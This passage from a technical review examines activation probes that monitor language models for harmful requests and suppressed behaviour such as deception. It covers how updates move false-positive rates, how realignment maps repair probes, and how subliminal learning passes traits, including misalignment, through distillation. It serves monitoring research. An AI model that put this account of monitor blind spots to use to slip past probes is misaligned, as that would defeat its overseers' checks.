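Shire and Kim measured how much real updates change the false-positive rate, using the same 18 tests in which their probes' AUC hardly changed. In each test, they chose a threshold at which the probe flagged at most 1% of a set of harmless prompts on the original model, then used the same threshold on the updated model. They repeated each test with 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, using one part to set the threshold and the other to measure the false-positive rate.

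The 18 tests covered 16 public updates, two of which were tested on two datasets. In the first phase, eight tests compared a base model with its instruct version, and a ninth compared the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of these nine tests. The second phase mostly tested updates to models that had already had some post-training. The rate at least doubled in two of those nine tests and fell by at least half in one. None of the 18 tests would have met Duan's criteria for a degraded probe, which use only the AUC.

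The table shows nine of the tests, the first five from the first phase.

| Update | Dataset | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | True-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 0.713 → 0.894 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 0.413 → 0.681 |
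| Llama 3.1 8B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.411 → 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 0.710 → 0.898 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 0.773 → 0.839 |
| OLMo-2 7B, supervised fine-tuning to preference training | WildGuardMix | 1.1 | 0.829 → 0.837 |
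| Mistral-7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.06 | 0.738 → 0.365 |

The largest rise was in Mistral-7B on the Aegis 2.0 prompts, where the average false-positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table lists this as a 17.4-fold rise, not 15-fold, because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 divisions.) In all ten tests where the false-positive rate at least doubled, the probe also caught more of the harmful prompts. In the update from Mistral-7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, the false-positive rate fell, and the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before.

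The two phases do not establish that a threshold transfers better across updates to a tuned model than from a base model to a tuned model, because the phases also differed in method. The first used raw text and mainly Aegis 2.0, whereas the second used chat templates for the instruct models and only WildGuardMix. The probe also averaged over different tokens in the two phases.

One of the two second-phase increases also came from OLMo-2's step from base model to supervised fine-tuning, which is not an update to a tuned model. Of the other eight updates, one at least doubled the rate and one at least halved it. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous paper that followed probes through the post-training of two other models and found that updates to a post-trained model moved the false-positive rate less than updates to its base did. The kind of update is therefore a plausible cause, though Shire and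 Kim's tests can't separate it from other possible causes.

The choice of token also matters. When Shire and Kim read the last token of the template instead of averaging over the message, both second-phase increases disappeared. The Llama update roughly halved the false-positive rate, and the update from Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had barely changed the rate under averaging, cut it to about a quarter. They also reselected the layer and regularisation for this comparison, so the token may not be the only cause. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a given update always moves the rate in the same direction.

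Some of the smaller changes are uncertain. In the first phase, 1,000 harmless prompts set the threshold, so it lay near the tenth-highest score, and a different sample would have moved it even without a model update. Shire and Kim tested whether each frozen threshold missed its target by more than this sampling error could explain. For the seven updates tested on Aegis 2.0, they found a clear difference only in Mistral and Gemma 2 at the 1% target, but in six of the seven at a 5% target, where more prompts determine the threshold.

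Safety training may move the scores more than other fine-tuning does. Shire and Kim briefly fine-tuned the Mistral base model with LoRA, once on Alpaca's everyday instructions and once on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate missed its 1% target by a factor of about 1.6 in the Alpaca version and about 10 in the safety-trained version, averaged over layers on a logarithmic scale. They trained each version only once, from a single base model, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

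At the layer chosen for the probe, the safety fine-tune moved the average harmless prompt about 51 units, with each coordinate scaled by its standard deviation. The movement was at about 88° to the probe's direction (cosine 0.041), but it was long enough to move the prompt about 51 × 0.041 ≈ 2.1 units along that direction, towards the harmful side. The Alpaca fine-tune hardly moved the average prompt along that direction.

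Errors can be much larger on harmless prompts that sound harmful than on a general set of harmless prompts. At a middle layer of Mistral, the frozen threshold flagged 5.3% of XSTest's safe prompts on the base model and 48% on the instruct version. A change of dataset can make a threshold inaccurate even when the model stays the same, and Tsatsos recommends recalibrating thresholds for each new dataset.

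### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim could explain most of the changes in the false-positive rate using only the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. Let these be μ₀ and σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. Their *two-moment model* replaces each old score s with

s̃ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀,

and calculates the share of these new scores that reach the old threshold. The formula shifts and stretches the distribution without changing its shape, so the scores do not have to be Gaussian.

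For example, suppose the old scores of harmless prompts are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.33, which gives a false-positive rate of 1%. An update then changes each score s to 0.5 + 1.2s, so the mean becomes 0.5 and the standard deviation 1.2. A prompt now reaches the threshold if its old score was at least about 1.52, which is true of 6.4% of harmless prompts. The shift in the mean alone would have given 3.4%, so the wider spread nearly doubles the rate.

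Before measuring any second-phase scores, Shire and Kim recorded a prediction that the model would match the actual change within a factor of 1.5 in at least 80% of cases. It did so in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73% for a version that allowed only a shift. But most of these combinations were easy to match because the rate had hardly changed. Among the 22 where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model succeeded in 77% and the shift-only version in 41%.

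The two-moment model explains a change in the false-positive rate only after the fact. It requires the updated model's scores on the same harmless prompts used to measure that rate, and anyone who has those scores can count the flags directly. It also leaves out harmful prompts, so a good fit is no evidence that the probe still detects them.

The same two numbers can serve as a quick check on stored harmless prompts. In the first phase, an estimate based on them detected 92% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the others. Counting flags on the stored prompts did about as well. A check based on Duan's AUC criteria detected only 2% of these cases. General similarity between the models' activations was also a poor guide. Between the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, a standard similarity measure was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every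 layer, yet the false-positive rate roughly tripled.

### From flag rate to prevalence

Evaluators often want to know the *prevalence* p, the share of inputs that really have some property. A probe gives them the flag rate q, the share of inputs it flags. Flags come from true positives and false positives, so

q = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Solving for p gives

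p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) derives this correction. Practitioners have used it since at least the 1960s, according to *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016). *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) shows that the simpler estimate of prevalence, q itself, is usually biased. It is right on average only when missed positives and false alarms cancel out.

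On the Mistral base model, the probe had a true-positive rate of 0.396 and a false-positive rate of 0.0101 on Aegis 2.0. If the true prevalence were 5%, the probe would flag 0.396 × 0.05 + 0.0101 × 0.95 ≈ 2.9% of prompts. The correction recovers the 5% prevalence from that flag rate.

The correction depends on using the right error rates. *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020) gives the condition for reusing old ones, which is that the inputs within each class have the same distribution as before and only the prevalence differs. A probe's inputs are activations, and these change when the evaluator switches to the tuned model, even if the prompts stay the same. The old error rates are therefore wrong for the tuned model unless the changes happen to leave both of them the same.

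Now suppose the evaluator applies the frozen probe to Mistral's instruct version, where the true-positive rate is 0.791 and the false-positive rate is 0.1512. With the same prevalence of 5%, the probe flags

q = 0.791 × 0.05 + 0.1512 × 0.95 ≈ 0.183.

If the evaluator corrects this with the sibling's error rates, the estimate is

p = (0.183 − 0.0101) / (0.396 − 0.0101) ≈ 0.45.

The estimated prevalence is 45%, nine times the true value. The uncorrected flag rate of 18% is closer to the truth, so the correction makes the error larger. The formula counts the extra false alarms as harmful prompts, then scales them up because it assumes the probe misses most harmful prompts. Even if the data contained no harmful prompts, the estimate would be 37%. With a true prevalence of 50%, it would be 119%, which is impossible and would therefore reveal the error.

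The same calculation can also underestimate prevalence. In the update from Mistral-7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, it would turn a true prevalence of 5% into an estimate of about 1.2%. A flag rate alone doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low, because a change in q can come from the prevalence or from either error rate.

Errors also accumulate when an evaluator counts conversations instead of prompts. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the probability that a harmless conversation with n prompts triggers at least one false alarm as 1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ, if false alarms are independent. For ten prompts, the rise in Mistral's FPR from 1.01% to 15.12% would increase this probability from about 10% to 81%. False alarms within a conversation are probably correlated, which would make both probabilities lower.

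### Re-setting the threshold

An evaluator can correct the false-positive rate without retraining the probe. They run harmless prompts through the tuned model, score the activations with the frozen probe, and choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than 1% of the prompts. This requires no labelled harmful prompts. In the nine first-phase tests, Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored harmless prompts and got average false-positive rates of 0.98% to 1.02%.

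The new threshold does not restore the old true-positive rate. On Mistral's instruct version, the probe caught 79% of the harmful Aegis prompts at the old threshold, mainly because it flagged so many prompts, both harmful and harmless. At the new threshold it caught 35%, slightly less than the 40% it had caught on the base model. In the first-phase tests on other models, the true-positive rate at the new threshold stayed close to its original value or rose above it.

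Re-setting the threshold still removes most of the error in the worked example. With a true prevalence of 5%, the probe now flags 0.351 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 ≈ 2.7% of prompts. If the evaluator keeps the sibling's true-positive rate of 0.396, the estimate is

p = (0.027 − 0.01) / (0.396 − 0.01) ≈ 0.044.

That is 4.4%, compared with 45% before. Once the false-positive rate is right, an error in the true-positive rate only multiplies the estimate by a constant factor, here about 0.88, so it can't produce an estimate of 37% when the true prevalence is zero.

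The factor can be much smaller if training has weakened the signal. If the tuned model's true-positive rate had fallen to 0.10, the same method would have given about 1.2%. The drop would not show up on the harmless prompts, because the new threshold would still flag 1% of them.

The number of harmless prompts also limits the precision. Gao gives the smallest number m that can certify a false-positive rate of at most α, with a probability δ of being wrong:

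m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

If a threshold's true false-positive rate were above α, the probability that all m harmless prompts scored below it would be less than (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this probability below δ = 0.05, an evaluator needs 59 prompts for a rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%. With only this many prompts, the evaluator must set the threshold at the highest harmless score, which may leave few harmful prompts above it. Shire and Kim calculate that even with 1,000 prompts, an estimated false-positive rate of 1% has a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points from sampling error. In the Mistral example, an error of that size would change the estimated prevalence by a little under one percentage point.

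The harmless prompts must also resemble the inputs under study. Gao tested probes on an AI agent that encountered malicious instructions in the text its tools returned. Two thresholds were set for a false-alarm rate of 10%, but their rates on new cases were 18.7% and 20.0%, even though the model had not changed.

Using unlabelled traffic instead of harmless prompts to set the threshold can bring back the original problem. One method finds the share of traffic that scored above the old threshold on the old model, then sets the new threshold to flag the same share on the new model. This assumes that the prevalence has not changed, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. When Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful prompts from 1% to 5% between the two samples, the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target on Aegis 2.0.

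Another method keeps the threshold but restandardises the activations with the tuned model's means and standard deviations. This worked fairly well when the prompts were half harmful and half harmless, as in the probe's training set. With traffic that was 99% harmless, the false-positive rate was about five to ten times too high on Aegis 2.0 and more than twenty times too high on WildGuardMix. The new mean lay near the centre of the harmless prompts instead of between the two classes, where the original mean had been, so subtracting it gave harmless prompts higher scores.

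### Why the true-positive rate needs labelled examples

A false-positive rate depends only on negatives, so harmless prompts alone cannot be used to measure the true-positive rate. Gao reports an extreme case from the agent tests, in which a probe with an AUC of 0.922 flagged none of 38 cases of unsafe behaviour at a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. Measuring the true-positive rate on the tuned model requires known positive examples.

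Public datasets supply these for harmful requests, so the evaluator can measure both error rates directly, even if the tuned model refuses every request. The evaluator still doesn't know whether the dataset's harmful requests are as easy to detect as those in the inputs under study.

The probe's true-positive rate is harder to measure for suppressed behaviour, because a refusal hides whether an input is a positive example. If the tuned model deceives users in one conversation in a thousand, the evaluator needs about 100,000 conversations to collect 100 examples, and a reliable way to recognise them. Prompts that get past refusals can supply more examples, but they also change the activations, so the rate measured on them may not apply to ordinary prompts.

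Prevalence estimates are imprecise when the probe's true-positive rate is measured on only a handful of examples. If the probe detects four out of ten positives, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true-positive rate runs from about 17% to 69%. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a flag rate of 2.7%, the prevalence could be from about 2.5% to 11%.

Negative labels can be uncertain too. A harmless recipe request is clearly a negative example for a probe that detects harmful requests. But for a probe that estimates whether the model would deceive someone, a refused prompt could be positive or negative. The evaluator can use prompts that the model answered honestly as negatives, but these may differ from the refused prompts in ways that affect the probe's score.

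With a reliable false-positive rate but no positive examples, the evaluator can still calculate a minimum prevalence. The true-positive rate can't exceed 1, so

p ≥ (q − FPR) / (1 − FPR).

In the Mistral example with the new threshold, this gives a lower bound of 1.7%, compared with a true prevalence of 5%. The bound holds only if the false-positive rate measured on the negatives also applies to the inputs under study, and sampling error in either rate can push the calculated bound above the true prevalence.

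## Fitting a map between the two models' activations

Resetting a frozen probe's threshold corrects its false-positive rate but leaves its direction unchanged. If safety training has moved the information the probe detects, an evaluator can try to map the activations back before applying the probe.

The evaluator runs the same prompts through both models and, for each prompt i, records an activation xᵢ from the sibling and yᵢ from the tuned model. They then fit a function f, called a *realignment map*, so that f(yᵢ) is as close as possible to xᵢ. When the tuned model processes a new input with activation y, the sibling's probe scores f(y) instead of y.

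The prompts don't need labels, which matters most for withheld answers such as Gemma's figure for roofers.

### Ridge and Procrustes maps

The usual choice is an affine map, f(y) = Ay + c, where A is a matrix and c a vector. The probe's score is then

w·(Ay + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·y + (w·c + b),

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe for the tuned model, with new weights and a new offset. An affine map therefore can't read anything that a linear probe trained on the tuned model couldn't. Its advantage is that it finds the weights without labels.

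*Ridge regression* chooses the A and c that minimise

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − (Ayᵢ + c)‖² + λ‖A‖².

The first term is the squared distance between the mapped activations and the sibling's. The second penalises large entries in A, so that the map depends less on chance patterns in the sample. A ridge map can rotate, stretch and mix coordinates in any combination.

*Orthogonal Procrustes* lines up the two models' average activations, x̄ and ȳ, and then allows only a rotation or reflection Q. It minimises

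Σᵢ ‖(xᵢ − x̄) − Q(yᵢ − ȳ)‖², subject to QᵀQ = I.

The condition QᵀQ = I means Q preserves lengths and angles. To find Q, one factorises the matrix Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ)ᵀ into a rotation U, a stretch S and another rotation Vᵀ. Dropping the stretch gives Q = UVᵀ.

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the probe reads the first, so a sibling activation of (3, 1) scores 3. Safety training then doubles the first coordinate and rotates the result 90° anticlockwise. The activation becomes (6, 1) and then (−1, 6), which the frozen probe scores as −1. If the two coordinates vary independently, the Procrustes map reverses the rotation, giving (6, 1) and a score of 6. A ridge map fitted on enough prompts with a tiny penalty also undoes the doubling, which returns the score to 3.

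The Procrustes map has doubled every score, which preserves the ranking but makes the sibling's threshold too low. If harmless prompts' scores on the sibling were Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.33 flagged 1% of them. It now flags about 12%.

Even the ranking is preserved only because the stretch happens to lie along the probe's direction. With a probe that adds the two coordinates, sibling activations of (1, 2) and (2, 0.5) would score 3 and 2.5. After the same training and Procrustes map, the scores would be 4 and 4.5, so the ranking would reverse.

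Ridge regression has a different weakness. Some of the variation in x can't be predicted from y, so least-squares predictions lie closer to the average than the true values do. If a map explains 64% of the variance in harmless prompts' scores, the mapped scores have only √0.64 = 0.8 times the original standard deviation. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on the original scores would then flag about 0.2% of harmless prompts, and it would also miss more harmful ones.

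### How well maps restore the ranking

In a benchmark, Duan found that many frozen probes deteriorated after fine-tuning, and also tried to repair them. The repair experiment covered 216 cells, 54 for each of the four properties. Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, using prompts that did not overlap with the test prompts. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70.

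In 105 cells the probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair. The map succeeded in all of the other 111 cells: 51 of the 54 for personal information, 27 for harmful requests, 24 for high-stakes situations and 9 for refusal-compliance.

The criterion is lenient. A probe whose AUC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71, with only a fifth of the loss recovered. But the recoveries were much better than required. For personal information, the updates had lowered the AUC by 0.13 to 0.15, and the best maps brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. For harmful requests, the AUC after repair was slightly higher than on the original model.

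Duan also tried random rotations, and maps fitted to shuffled pairs, in which each activation from the updated model was paired with the original model's activation for a different prompt. Both made the probes much worse. A successful map therefore depends on matching the two models' activations prompt by prompt, not just matching their overall averages and spreads.

Other evidence is less favourable. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous study that followed probes through the post-training of Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Maps fitted without labels closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a probe retrained on each checkpoint. But some levelled off below the retrained probe's performance, and some did worse than using the frozen probe without a map.

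*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) examined how complicated a map needs to be. Dingeto fitted probes to small models and then kept training the models. Within 1,500 steps, the probes performed near chance in all three runs. Probes also failed completely when he moved them between models trained from different random starts. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs restored performance in all nine cases.

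When he restricted the map to a rotation, it recovered about half of what the probes had lost. Recovering nearly all of it required an additional non-rotational change with a *rank* of about 16 to 64. (A change of rank 16 depends on only 16 numbers computed from the activation, however many entries the activation has.) Maps of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost nothing. Continued training had therefore rotated the whole space and also stretched or mixed a few dozen directions. A Procrustes map can't undo that stretching or mixing.

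These figures for rotation and rank come from three pairs of models. Only one pair was the same model before and after continued training, and the other two pairs were models trained from different random starts. The speed of the decay is also a poor guide to released models, where frozen probes often still rank inputs accurately after full chat training.

### How well maps restore the rates

Duan did not state which fitting method the repair used, so Shire and Kim tried both ridge and Procrustes. They applied the maps in their 18 tests on public models and to nine LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, keeping the probe and its 1% threshold fixed. Every mapped probe kept its AUC by a criterion adapted from Duan's, but the frozen probes had already met it, so there was no ranking to repair.

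The false-positive rate did need correcting in many of these tests. The table shows how often a map fitted on 1,000 stored harmless prompts left the rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5.

| Group of tests | Ridge map | Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, mostly base to instruct | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second phase, mostly updates to post-trained models | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| LoRA fine-tunes | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

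In the second phase, only three of the nine updates had changed the false-positive rate by more than a factor of 1.5 before the ridge map was applied. The map therefore seems to have spoiled six thresholds that were still roughly right.

Least squares tends to shrink scores towards the average, which could explain this, but Shire and Kim's evidence for that explanation is mixed. They predicted that a Procrustes map would keep the spread of the scores within 5% of the original, while a ridge map would reduce it to between 70% and 95%, but that prediction failed. They also predicted that Procrustes would restore the false-positive rate better than ridge in at least five of seven pairs of models. This held in the run the prediction was meant for, but when they used their selected probes and averaged over all layers, Procrustes did better in only two of the seven pairs.

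The number of prompts may matter as much. Mistral's activations have 4,096 entries, so the matrix A has nearly 17 million. A thousand prompts supply only about 4 million numbers to fit them with. Where the data don't determine the map, the ridge penalty pulls A towards zero, which discards variation that the probe may need. Shire and Kim's Procrustes map instead changes the activations as little as it can, a sensible default for two models with the same starting weights. A ridge penalty on A − I, where I is the identity matrix, would give ridge regression the same default, though neither study tested it. Dingeto had about 7,000 pairs for activations with at most 768 entries, which may be one reason his affine maps worked so well.

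An evaluator can set a new threshold after applying the map, as with a frozen probe. The harmless prompts used to set it should differ from those used to fit the map, because a flexible map reproduces the sibling's scores more closely on its fitting prompts than on new ones. With the Procrustes map, the remaining errors in the false-positive rate came almost entirely from a shift and a stretch in the harmless scores, which a new threshold can correct.

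Neither step shows how many positive examples the probe catches. Shire and Kim cite another anonymous paper, on probes that predict a model's mistakes, which shows that no map computed from unlabelled scores alone can be right for every update. If scores rise on the same inputs after an update, the update may have shifted only the scores, or the model may be making more mistakes. The unlabelled scores could be identical in both cases. The same ambiguity affects a probe for suppressed behaviour, because safety training may have changed the behaviour as well as the activations.

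### Maps between models of different sizes

A ridge map can also connect activations of different lengths, so a small model can stand in for a large one. Two models of different sizes can't share all their starting weights, so the small model is not a sibling in the sense used here. But if such maps work, affine maps between siblings should probably be at least as feasible.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map exists between the activations of any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. They assume that both models represent a text x by the same underlying vector of features g(x), which each model compresses into its own space:

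small(x) = P g(x) + p, and large(x) = R g(x) + r.

If g(x) can be recovered from the small model's activation, then

large(x) = R P⁺ (small(x) − p) + r,

where P⁺ reverses the compression P as far as possible. The right-hand side is an affine function of small(x).

The argument depends on two conditions. First, the small model must retain every feature the large one uses, because P⁺ can't recover features that are missing. Second, both models must activate the same features with the same strength on every text. Fine-tuning can break the second condition even when the models are the same size. Galichin and colleagues found that base and chat models activated different features on the same tokens.

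As a test, Bello and colleagues fitted affine maps from smaller models to larger ones and used them to transfer steering vectors. In one example, they mapped a vector that made a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model write about dogs into the 9-billion-parameter version. The larger model normally continued a passage about religion in an ordinary way, but it wrote about a dog-catcher and fleas when they added the vector.

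Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) also transferred steering vectors through learned maps in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families (*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*). Their vectors made models refuse harmful prompts or removed backdoors, behaviours set off by a hidden trigger. They used autoencoders, networks that encode an activation and decode it into the other model's space, to switch between the behaviour of a base model and its fine-tuned version.

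The two approaches imply different views of how complex the map needs to be. If the linear hypothesis is right, an affine map should be enough, whereas an autoencoder can also learn curved relationships. Affine maps might also have worked on the models where autoencoders succeeded. An evaluator can test whether an affine map is enough for a given pair of models by fitting both kinds of map on the same prompts and comparing their errors on new ones.

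Successful steering is only indirect evidence that a probe will transfer. Steering the large model involves mapping a vector v from the small model and adding the result, Av, to the large model's activations. Using the small model's probe requires a map in the opposite direction, from the large model's activations to the small model's. Steering can also succeed with a roughly correct vector, because it only has to push the output towards dogs or refusal, whereas a probe's score has to fall on the correct side of a threshold.

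### Prompts where safety training acted

A map fitted on ordinary text can be accurate on that text but wrong on prompts that the tuned model refuses. Suppose the two models' activations are equal on ordinary prompts, but safety training adds a vector δ to the tuned model's activations on refused prompts. The best map for ordinary prompts changes nothing, so it leaves δ in place, and the score for every refused prompt is off by w·δ.

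An evaluator can check for this without labels by holding out some refused prompts, running both models on them, and comparing the mapped score w·f(y) + b with the sibling's own score w·x + b. If the scores differ much more on refused prompts than on ordinary ones, the map does not account for the change that safety training made.

The obvious remedy is to include refused prompts when fitting the map, but a perfect map would then return f(y) = x for every prompt, and the probe would give the same score as on the sibling. The evaluator would learn nothing from the tuned model that they couldn't learn by running the sibling alone.

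Fitting the map treats differences between the two models as errors. This is harmless when the probe detects a property of the request, because a request for a bomb recipe is dangerous whichever model receives it, but it is a serious fault when the two models might really differ. Suppose the base model would put the figure for roofers at 12 per cent and the chat version, if it answered, would say 8. A map fitted on occupation prompts learns to turn the 8 into 12.

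It therefore seems safer to fit the map on prompts where there is no reason to expect the models to disagree, then test it where they are known to disagree. The Gemma chat model never refused to estimate an occupation's annual income, so its income figures are available for this test. An evaluator could select occupations for which the chat and base versions gave clearly different incomes and see which figure the mapped probe predicts. If it predicts the base version's figure, its predictions for roofers will probably also reflect the base version's estimates rather than the chat version's.

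### Maps that learn the label

A map fitted without labels can still learn them indirectly. In ridge regression, mapping the tuned model's activations and then applying the sibling's probe gives exactly the same scores as regressing the sibling's probe scores on those activations with the same penalty, so the sibling's scores act as labels. If the fitting prompts include harmful and harmless requests, the map can pick up any clue that separates them, such as the word "bomb", and turn it into a high probe score. An autoencoder has even more freedom to do this. The mapped probe may then have a high AUC even if the tuned model no longer represents harm as the sibling did.

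Duan's shuffled pairs don't rule this out, because shuffling destroys the clues too. A better control is to fit the same kind of map from word counts to the sibling's activations. If the sibling's probe ranks inputs just as well on that map's output, the wording of the prompts is enough to explain the result. The evaluator can also fit the map on prompts unrelated to the property and check whether it still repairs the probe. Duan used one map for four different probes, which is some reassurance, since a map that had learned only to recognise harmful requests would not have repaired the probe for personal information.

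### Information that is no longer there

No map can restore information that the tuned model's activations have lost. Dingeto caused such a loss by training models to move their activations towards reconstructions of those activations. Afterwards, neither the original probes nor newly trained ones could detect content that had previously been readable. The models still predicted text as well as before, so the loss didn't show in their ordinary performance.

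Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Dingeto gave Pythia-160M, a small open model, extra training that made certain words in the preceding text easy to read from its activations. A new probe could then identify with 99% accuracy which of 64 words had appeared eight tokens earlier. He then trained the model on web text without the extra objective, fitting new probes as he went. Their accuracy fell to 32% after 250 steps and 17% after 2,000, close to the 14% for a model that had never received the extra training.

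A linear probe trained on labelled examples from the tuned model can test whether its activations are missing the information. If this probe stays near chance while the sibling's probe works on the sibling, then neither a linear probe nor an affine map can recover the property from the tuned model at that layer. The property may still be recoverable at another layer or with a nonlinear probe.

When the model withholds an answer, the evaluator lacks the labels for this test and may not be able to tell from the map's output that anything is missing. If the chat version of Gemma had lost its figure for roofers, it would still represent roofing as outdoor manual work. A map fitted on other occupations could use that to produce a believable percentage, but the percentage would describe manual workers in general rather than what the chat version would say about roofers.

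## Distilled models and models of different origin

An evaluator who cannot get a sibling model may still have a model trained on the tuned model's answers, or one of similar ability from another developer. How far a probe or test result from such a model applies to the tuned model depends on whether the two share starting weights, outputs, or only a large part of their training data.

### What distillation copies

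In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. One form uses the teacher's probabilities for the next token. A model first gives every token a score, called a *logit*, and then converts the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ).

The *temperature* τ is normally 1, and raising it evens out the probabilities. Three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0 have probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1, and 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 2. Training adjusts the student to minimise

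L = τ² Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i),

averaged over the positions in the text, where p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the same temperature. The sum is the *KL divergence*, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. The factor τ² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

In the other form, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict them token by token, as in supervised fine-tuning. This works even when a company offers the teacher only through an online interface. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also uses a mixture of the two forms, *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token.

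All these methods constrain the student's outputs but not its activations. Suppose the teacher computes its logits from its last activation h as z = Uh. A student whose activation is Qh, where Q is a rotation, can use the output matrix UQᵀ and get UQᵀQh = Uh. Its logits match the teacher's on every input, so its distillation loss is zero. But if Q moves the coordinate that a frozen probe reads, the probe will score the student on something unrelated. A real student's activations are even less constrained, because it only has to match the teacher approximately, and only on the training text.

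### Whose weights the student started from

DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model. The distilled model's starting weights therefore came from the Qwen base, not from R1, its teacher. Tsatsos moved probes from the base to the distilled model. After distillation, the two models' activations on the same prompt still had a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 in the four families he tested. Because he moved probes between models with shared starting weights, we can't infer from his results whether a probe would transfer from R1 to its students.

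Outsiders who can only query a tuned model might collect its answers and train an open model from another family on them. The student's outputs would then resemble the tuned model's, but its weights would have a different origin, and its activation vectors might differ in length.

Such a student also can't learn an answer that the teacher never gives. If the chat version of Gemma refuses every question about roofers, its text contains no figure to copy, and any figure the student gives must come from its own pre-training. Training on the teacher's probabilities might pass on a little more, because a teacher that nearly always refuses still assigns some probability to other replies.

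### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also pass on traits that do not appear in the training text. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, *subliminal learning*, in 2025. A teacher model with a trait such as a preference for owls generates unrelated text, such as number sequences. A student starts from the same model as the teacher and trains on this text after a filter removes anything that refers to the trait. A control student trains on numbers from a model without the trait. When asked for its favourite animal, the first student names the teacher's favourite more often than the control does.

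Cloud and colleagues passed animal preferences and misalignment from one model to another through training data consisting of numbers, code and written reasoning. This mostly failed when the two models had different starting weights.

They also proved a theorem that explains why shared starting weights help. Let θ₀ be the shared weights, Δ_T the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and J the matrix that says how much each output changes when each weight changes, computed at θ₀ on the unrelated inputs. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

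Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T, and therefore Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step can't move against the teacher's change, Δ_T, and it moves partly along Δ_T whenever that change affects the outputs. If Δ_T came from a small gradient step that strengthened the trait, the student's step also strengthens it.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and one output. Raising the first weight by 1 raises the output by 1, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 2. Training then raises the teacher's first weight by 0.1, which raises its output by 0.1. A student with the same starting weights learns to match that output by raising both weights, the second twice as much as the first. In a student with different starting weights, raising the first weight might lower the output. That student would lower its first weight to match the same increase in output, moving the weight in the opposite direction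 from the teacher's.

The derivation in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) depends on the same condition, that J is identical in the two models at the start. The theorem also covers only the first small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared weights.

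Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over a whole training run. They used a small handwritten-digit classifier with three spare outputs besides the ten for the digits. They trained a teacher to classify the digits, then trained a student with the same initial weights only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% by chance.

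The student's training steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time, with an average cosine of 0.0075. Removing that component whenever it appeared reduced accuracy to 10%, but the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before. A very weak alignment can therefore add up over many steps, at least in a network this small.

### Replications and corrections

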